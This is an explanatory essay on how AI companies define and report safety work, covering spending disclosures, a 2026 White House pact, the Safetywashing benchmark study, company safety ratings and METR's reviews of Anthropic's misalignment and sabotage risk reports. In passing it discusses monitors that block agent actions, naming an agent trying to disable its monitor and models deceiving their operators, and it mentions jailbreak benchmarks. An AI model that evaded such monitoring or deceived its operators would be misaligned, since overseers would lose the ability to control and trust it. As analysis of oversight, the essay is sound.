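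Anthropic also warned against treating the figure as a measure of effort. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company said that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. That's a fair point about much of the field, since a researcher can spend a month working out why a small model lies and use very few chips. But OpenAI's 2023 plan would have used a huge amount of compute because automated researchers would do the work. If other companies adopt similar plans, a low share of compute will become harder to excuse.

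EconoTimes reports a single figure, 6%, for safety work. Readers would need to know what it includes before using it in the dispute over definitions, for instance whether it covers training Claude, Anthropic's model, to refuse requests for malicious code or hateful jokes. If the 6% were all alignment research, it would be three times what the invented company spends on alignment, but if it were mostly refusal training, the part spent on alignment might be less than that company's.

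Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and use its internal data to monitor figures like these. The evaluators could check how Anthropic sorts its projects and whether it has added them up correctly.

### What investors and senators hear

A month after that report, Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before such a sale, opens with an account of how the company is run. Anthropic's legal form obliges it to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' profits, and the company calls this consistent with its commitment to AI safety. A trust whose members are supposed to know about AI safety, national security and other fields can elect a majority of the directors. These opening pages describe a structure for taking safety seriously but contain no figures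 for safety staff or spending.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the filing in detail in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and playing down the danger as well. The review's ten main takeaways include $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy compute, but no amount for safety.

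Investors may see safety spending as money that won't become profit, so a company addressing them has a reason to make it sound modest. This complicates the charge that developers claim too much credit for safety, which assumes that they want to look as safe as possible. A safety spending figure in a share-offering document would be more credible than one on a company's website, because directors can face lawsuits for misleading investors and would have little to gain by inflating the number.

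Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company said much less about the risks to everybody else, and called for a second kind of prospectus for the public. IPO filings exist to protect buyers of shares, so this is a criticism of the rules as much as of Anthropic.

OpenAI gave senators a far more detailed account of safety work when they asked about sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent. Park (2024), the company's policy head for the United States and Canada, replied on December 20 with a long list of measures:

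- OpenAI removed sexually explicit material from its training data and trained its models to refuse many kinds of forbidden requests.
- It checked uploaded images against a database of known abusive pictures.
- For Sora, its video generator, it used classifiers, programs that sort material into allowed and forbidden, and had testers try to make sexual deepfakes.
- It gave other developers a free moderation tool.
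- In the first half of 2024 it reported 3,252 pieces of content to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children.

All of this is content moderation, and Park called part of it a "safety stack". That isn't misleading, because the senators had asked about one present harm and got an answer detailed enough to follow up. The letter would be misleading only if someone cited it as evidence that OpenAI was dealing with superintelligence.

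One item, a ban on erotic content, doesn't fit comfortably even under the broad definition. Park wrote that OpenAI applied the ban to all its tools, which would rule out a drawing of two imaginary adults. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety by the harm that a project aims to prevent, and it isn't obvious whom such a drawing harms. Banning all erotic content may be the most reliable way to stop the pictures that do hurt people. But part of the ban is a decision about what sort of product to sell, the kind of decision Christiano wanted to keep separate from alignment.

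The figure of 3,252 also has limits. It could double because of better detection or more abuse, and it doesn't show how many people OpenAI employs to deal with either.

System cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards, also don't show how much work went into addressing each kind of harm. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 covered biased and hateful output as well as weapons and the possibility that a model might seek power. Cards like this one help by listing the harms separately, but they describe what a company tested and found. If a model passed forty tests for harmful content and four for dangerous autonomy, a reader still couldn't tell which set took more work, since one test of autonomy may take weeks to build.

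### Teams promised to the White House

The newest promises are less specific. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the agreement covers, among other things, independent audits and protection against unintended access to computer systems. These two items suggest more concern with security and control than with bias or deepfakes.

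Each company agreed that by December 31 it will form an internal team "to monitor model safety", hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

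The list of deadlines doesn't define "model safety" or give a minimum size for the team. A company could meet the deadline by hiring 50 people to look for signs that its models are deceiving their operators, or by renaming its moderation department. In either case, a newspaper could truthfully report that the company had formed a safety team.

Earlier promises had been clearer about this. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out the commitments companies made to the Biden administration, also groups several kinds of harm under the heading "Safety". But it lists misuse, societal risks and national security concerns, such as biological and cyber threats, as areas in which companies would have people attack their models to find weaknesses. A broad definition does much less harm to accountability when its parts are listed, because outsiders can ask about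 each one.

The word "superintelligence" made OpenAI's 2023 pledge narrow, but its meaning has since changed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the new White House Accord on Super Intelligence uses the term to refer broadly to AI. If OpenAI promised today to align "super intelligence" in this sense, the promise would cover work such as making a chatbot less rude.

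### Work that serves both purposes

Separate accounts are hard to keep because much of the work on Park's list deals with more than one kind of harm. For example, a company can filter recipes for nerve gas out of its training data in the same way that it filters out pornography.

Suppose the invented company runs a classifier that checks every message its users send for fraud, sexual images of children and attempts to make weapons. The classifier costs 6 of the 15 units for moderation. The company would save 0.2 units if it stopped checking for weapons, and 1 unit if it checked only for weapons. The other 4.8 units pay for reading the messages, which it would have to do in either case.

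An accountant could assign 0.2 units of the shared cost to the search for weapons, or as much as 5, and defend either figure. The company's narrow total would be 5.2 or 10, while its broad total would be 20 in both cases. People who favor a broad definition can fairly claim this as an advantage, because a company can't inflate a broad total by moving shared costs between categories. Under a narrow definition, it could nearly double its apparent work on catastrophic risk without doing anything new.

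Refusal training raises the same problem, and counting examples may be a poor way to divide its cost. If a tenth of the requests a model learns to refuse concern weapons, a company could assign a tenth of the cost to catastrophic misuse. But those requests might take most of the effort, because it takes an expert to recognize a dangerous question about viruses, while almost anyone can recognize a racial slur.

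Classifying the catastrophic share is a further problem. A model that refuses to help a terrorist is doing what its developer intends, so some people would call the training that taught it to refuse "alignment". But that training may do little to prevent loss of control, because a model can refuse every dangerous request from its users and still do something its developer never wanted during a long task that nobody thought dangerous.

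Companies' monitoring of their own AI agents is even harder to classify. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's live monitoring system checks what agents are about to do, and that in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to human reviewers.

Stopping one of the blocked agents was plainly work on catastrophic risk if the agent was trying to disable its monitor, but the sort of precaution any company takes with its computers if it was about to delete the wrong folder. The same system catches both, and Anthropic would want it even if nobody there believed in the danger of losing control of AI. The system is no less useful against that danger, but its cost is poor evidence of how much the company would give up for safety.

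### What a separated report would list

Companies could avoid most of these disputes by publishing the parts along with the total. A useful report would have separate lines for:

- alignment and control, including research on models more powerful than today's
- tests and safeguards against catastrophic misuse, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks
- present harms, divided by type, so that a cut to work on bias doesn't disappear behind an increase for deepfakes
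- shared systems, with a list of the harms each one covers and no attempt to split the cost

Each line would need figures for staff, money and compute, as both amounts and percentages, and the company would have to calculate the percentages from the same base every year. Whenever it moved a project from one line to another, it would restate the earlier figures. When it made a pledge, it would state which line the pledge applied to and how much it already devoted to that line. If OpenAI had done this in 2023, there would hardly have been an argument about what "safety" meant, because anyone could have looked up the line for superintelligence.

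Reports like this would help both sides of the dispute. Someone who studies deepfakes has as much reason to want the third line as Christiano has to want the first. They wouldn't have to agree on a definition, since each could add up the lines they count as safety work.

Companies would object, sometimes with good reason. Rivals could use detailed figures to work out where a company was putting its best people. Staff would spend time sorting their work into categories, and researchers who wanted bigger budgets would learn to put their work in whichever category was in favor. Outside evaluators could limit this by sampling projects and checking how the company had categorized them. The auditors due under the White House agreement might do the same if asked.

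Spending is also a poor measure of results. A company that found a cheaper and more effective way to catch requests for help with weapons would report lower spending, even though its protection had improved.

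## Benchmarks and outside ratings as checks on safety claims

Outsiders who can't see how a company spends its money can still test its models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models and score in the same way. When a new model scores higher than an old one on a benchmark for honesty or bias, its developer may announce that safety has improved. But the new model is usually better at nearly everything, and its score may be higher only because it interprets the questions more accurately.

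In 2024 Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, tried to find out how often this happens. Their study, *Safetywashing*, has the same title as the 2022 forum post but uses the word mainly for cases where developers misrepresent gains in general capability as progress on safety.

### How the study compared safety with capability

Ren and colleagues worked in five steps:

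1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more because its scores were more spread out.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of the 12 benchmarks on which the models differed most. This mix captured about 71% of the variation. A model's capabilities score is its total on the mix, or (B · PC₁)ᵢ for model i, where B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ the list of weights.
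4. They scored the same models on safety benchmarks, reversing some scales so that a higher number always meant a safer model.
5. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, which compares rankings. It is 100% if the models come in the same order on both, −100% if the order is reversed, and near zero if the rankings are unrelated.

For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a "safety" benchmark that correlates with them as strongly is measuring much the same thing. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40% low.

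| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, judged by which answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment, judged by which answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Recognizing moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
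| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (tricks to get around refusals) | Three attacks from HarmBench | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP, three parts | −87.5% to −81.1% |

Scores on the three main bias benchmarks were much less correlated with capability than scores on the two alignment benchmarks. Just by training a bigger model, a developer could expect a better alignment score but not a better bias score. This counts against the assumption that companies can pass off ordinary progress as safety most easily in research on present harms.

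The pattern doesn't hold for every present harm, though. TruthfulQA, the benchmark in the table closest to misinformation, had a correlation of 81.2%. Two other bias tests also had correlations above 75%. One was the "disambiguated" half of BBQ, whose questions include enough information to answer them. For example, if a passage states that the grandson, not the grandfather, couldn't use the phone, a model only needs to read it correctly. BBQ includes these questions as a contrast with its ambiguous ones, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on the disambiguated half as a safety measure.

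The alignment result also gives little reason to stop studying alignment. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether answers suit people's preferences, and people prefer clever answers. Someone like Christiano, who worries that a system might work against its operators, would never have taken its popularity as evidence against that risk. The high correlations are, however, a good reason to stop citing these benchmarks as evidence of safety.

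Ren and colleagues conclude that tests of weapons knowledge are not prone to safetywashing, because a more capable model knows more about pathogens and so gets a worse score. More capable models do score worse, but a correlation with capability of −87.5% is as strong as one of +87.5%, and a company could improve its score by releasing a weaker model.

With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 39% in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so all three main bias results are compatible with no relationship. Eight of the models were also different sizes of one model, Qwen-1.5, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 26 unrelated models.

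### Safety as whatever scaling won't fix

Ren and colleagues use these results to define AI safety, for machine learning research, as a set of research goals that tests can separate from general progress in capability. They want every new safety benchmark to be published with its capabilities correlation, and developers to claim improved safety only when it has improved more than capability alone would explain.

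Unlike under the broad and narrow definitions, the scale of the harm doesn't matter under this one. Research on biased loan decisions can qualify even when research on supervising superintelligence doesn't. Ren and colleagues accept that a benchmark with a low correlation may still be bad.

They want extra work to go where it does the most good, so if bigger models will stop inventing legal cases anyway, they think a safety researcher should work on a problem that will persist or get worse. But an improvement made for commercial reasons still prevents harm, and a lawyer who avoids a fine benefits whether or not the improvement was separable from capability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count a project that aimed to prevent such errors as safety work. Ren's definition is better suited to deciding who deserves extra credit or a grant than to deciding which work protects people.

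It also requires a comparison across models, which can mislead about a single method. If researchers applied a new technique to one model and its stated uncertainty became more accurate, that would be real progress, even if scores on the benchmark they used also rise with capability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this for one measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), but they don't trust developers to keep to such careful comparisons.

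### Later tests

The 2024 scores are dated, because the study's most capable models were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, and developers have since turned chatbots into agents that use tools and carry out long tasks. Later studies have used other benchmarks and measures of capability, and their results differ.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each as safe or unsafe. The headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model labeled correctly correlated at only 0.16. So whether the benchmark appears to measure capability can depend on how researchers score the same answers.

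The headline score is also flawed because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.690, a higher score than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of 0.85 with nine models, but it fell to 0.16 as they added more, which is a reason for caution about anyone's results from a couple of dozen models.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), a study of robot planning, shows how gains in capability can look like gains in safety. It measures separately how often a model's plans would work and how far the model tries to plan safely. Between a small Llama model and one more than a hundred times larger, the share of workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the measure of safe intention rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. Multiplying the two gives a rough rate of plans that are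 both workable and safe, which rose from 0.2% to 27%. If safe intention hadn't improved, the larger model would still have reached about 22%.

Other results are mixed on whether more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its Chatbot Arena rating. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer, though it excluded tasks the agents failed to carry out. In *SafeRBench* (2025), larger models were safer in some model families, but one very large model often treated malicious requests as if they had a legitimate purpose.

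For present harms, the newest evidence resembles Ren's bias results. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models handle situations involving human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable of the 15 models and had the widest gap between the two scores. Finding out whether a particular safety score merely reflects capability requires checking that score on current models, as Ren and colleagues recommended.

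### Moderation would pass the test

Checking whether safety benchmark scores correlate with general capability can catch a company that presents a more capable model as a safer one. It doesn't address the charge about credit, which concerns content moderation. A bigger model doesn't automatically bring moderation with it, so a company that worked only on moderation could honestly claim the safety progress beyond capability gains that Ren and colleagues ask for.

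The way researchers usually test safety makes this more likely. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), they generally measure safety by whether a model refuses harmful questions. HarmBench, the source of the jailbreak results above, includes requests about harassment, misinformation, cybercrime, and biological and chemical weapons, so a single refusal rate combines the results for all of them.

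A test might have 100 requests of each of these four kinds. Suppose the old model refuses 60 of each, while the new one refuses 95 about harassment and 95 about misinformation, but only 50 about cybercrime and 50 about weapons. The overall refusal rate rises from 60% to 72.5%, even though the new model is more dangerous in the two categories that most concern people worried about mass casualties. The two models could be equally capable, so a correlation with capability wouldn't reveal the problem. Separate results for each category would, and Ren and colleagues give them in their appendix.

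### Grades that depend on what counts

Ratings of whole companies cover more than benchmarks can. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers in six domains. The Current Harms domain covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use. Existential Safety covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, monitoring of its own models, technical research and support for outside researchers. The other four domains are risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing.

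Seven experts assigned the grades, among them Krueger and Sneha Revanur, whose youth organization campaigns on algorithmic bias and other issues. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores. One domain covers present harms and another covers existential safety, so each of these counts for a sixth of the overall score.

Readers can therefore work out roughly what would happen if the institute drew the boundary elsewhere. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 means that its six domain scores add up to 15.96. Its D+ for existential safety stands for a score of at least 1.3 but less than 1.7. Subtracting that and dividing by five gives an average of 2.85 to 2.93 for the rest. The same calculation for every company gives these ranges:

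| Company | Overall score | Current Harms | Existential Safety | Score without Current Harms | Score without Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | D+ | 2.59–2.65 | 2.85–2.93 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | D+ | 2.28–2.34 | 2.40–2.48 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D | 1.95–2.01 | 2.15–2.21 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D− | F | 1.38–1.44 | 1.44–1.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | C− | F | 0.66–0.72 | 0.92–1.06 |
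| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | C− | F | 0.64–0.70 | 0.90–1.04 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | F | 0.64–0.78 | 0.64–0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− | F | 0.36–0.42 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | 0.26–0.40 | 0.26–0.40 |

If existential safety is left out, Anthropic's overall grade rises from C+ to B− and OpenAI's from C to C+, though neither company has done anything differently. This illustrates the complaint about credit for developers, because the leaders look better when a rating omits the domain in which every company does badly. A customer who sees only Anthropic's C+ can't tell that its grades range from B+ for information sharing to D+ for existential safety.

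Leaving out present harms mainly helps xAI. It ranks seventh overall, but without that domain it is about level with Z.ai and Alibaba and might come fifth. It failed Current Harms partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of minors. Critics of narrow definitions would expect a rating that ignored present harms to favor such a company. Meta ranks fourth overall, but on present harms alone it falls behind Z.ai and Alibaba and ties with DeepSeek. One reviewer cited its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding.

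The top three places hardly depend on how AI safety is defined. Anthropic ranks first under either definition, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay ahead of Meta. The choice of domains affects the leaders' scores more than their ranking.

The grades are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, and that only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. A company that has good practices but discloses little would score badly. The information-sharing domain also gives credit for answering the survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists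 agree that it is safe, so a company's grade depends partly on its position in the dispute.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the Current Harms domain probably understates harm because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents. Environmental costs, effects on schools and the concentration of power are hard to grade, and much of the ethics community's work concerns such problems. One reviewer objected that companies' own risk assessments use an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and miss risks that are already killing people.

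SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies more narrowly, on their published safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes how SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for a principle that a framework doesn't mention to 100% for exemplary measures. The rating deals mainly with catastrophic risks because the frameworks do. In July 2025 Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

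Meta was slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in that rating but is well behind in the 2026 index. The two ratings are a year apart, so the companies may have changed. A cleaner comparison is within the index, whose safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators with the institute's own graders. Google DeepMind leads Meta by only one step in that domain, C to C−, and xAI comes fifth with a D. The domain grades a company's plans for catastrophic risks, so its record on children's safety or its users' deepfakes hardly affect the result. A good grade also doesn't prove that anyone at the company follows the plans.

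### METR's review of one claim

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has also tried checking whether the evidence supports a company's argument that some risk is low. Its first such review with Anthropic, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the claim that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, so the reviewers saw more than the public did.

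In October 2026 METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

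METR judged the evidence and not the effort, so Anthropic could have used a fifth of its computing power for alignment and still received this verdict. Devoting a lot of resources to safety would therefore do much less to satisfy this review than to earn a good grade for publishing policies. Ren and colleagues worried that companies would get credit for safety when a model had only become more capable. METR, by contrast, considered the risk low mostly because the models weren't capable enough. That protection will weaken as Anthropic improves them.

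METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Such reviews can also change what a company publishes. After examining an earlier risk report's section on whether AI could automate AI research, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

The October review covers one kind of catastrophe. Anthropic's risk report has separate sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons, and doesn't cover bias, deepfakes or bad advice to teenagers. Its conclusion would be the same if Anthropic had halved its work on all of these. It also can't show how many people work on alignment or whether another developer's models are riskier.

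METR would need the same access to every company to compare them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies with failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, did not take part.
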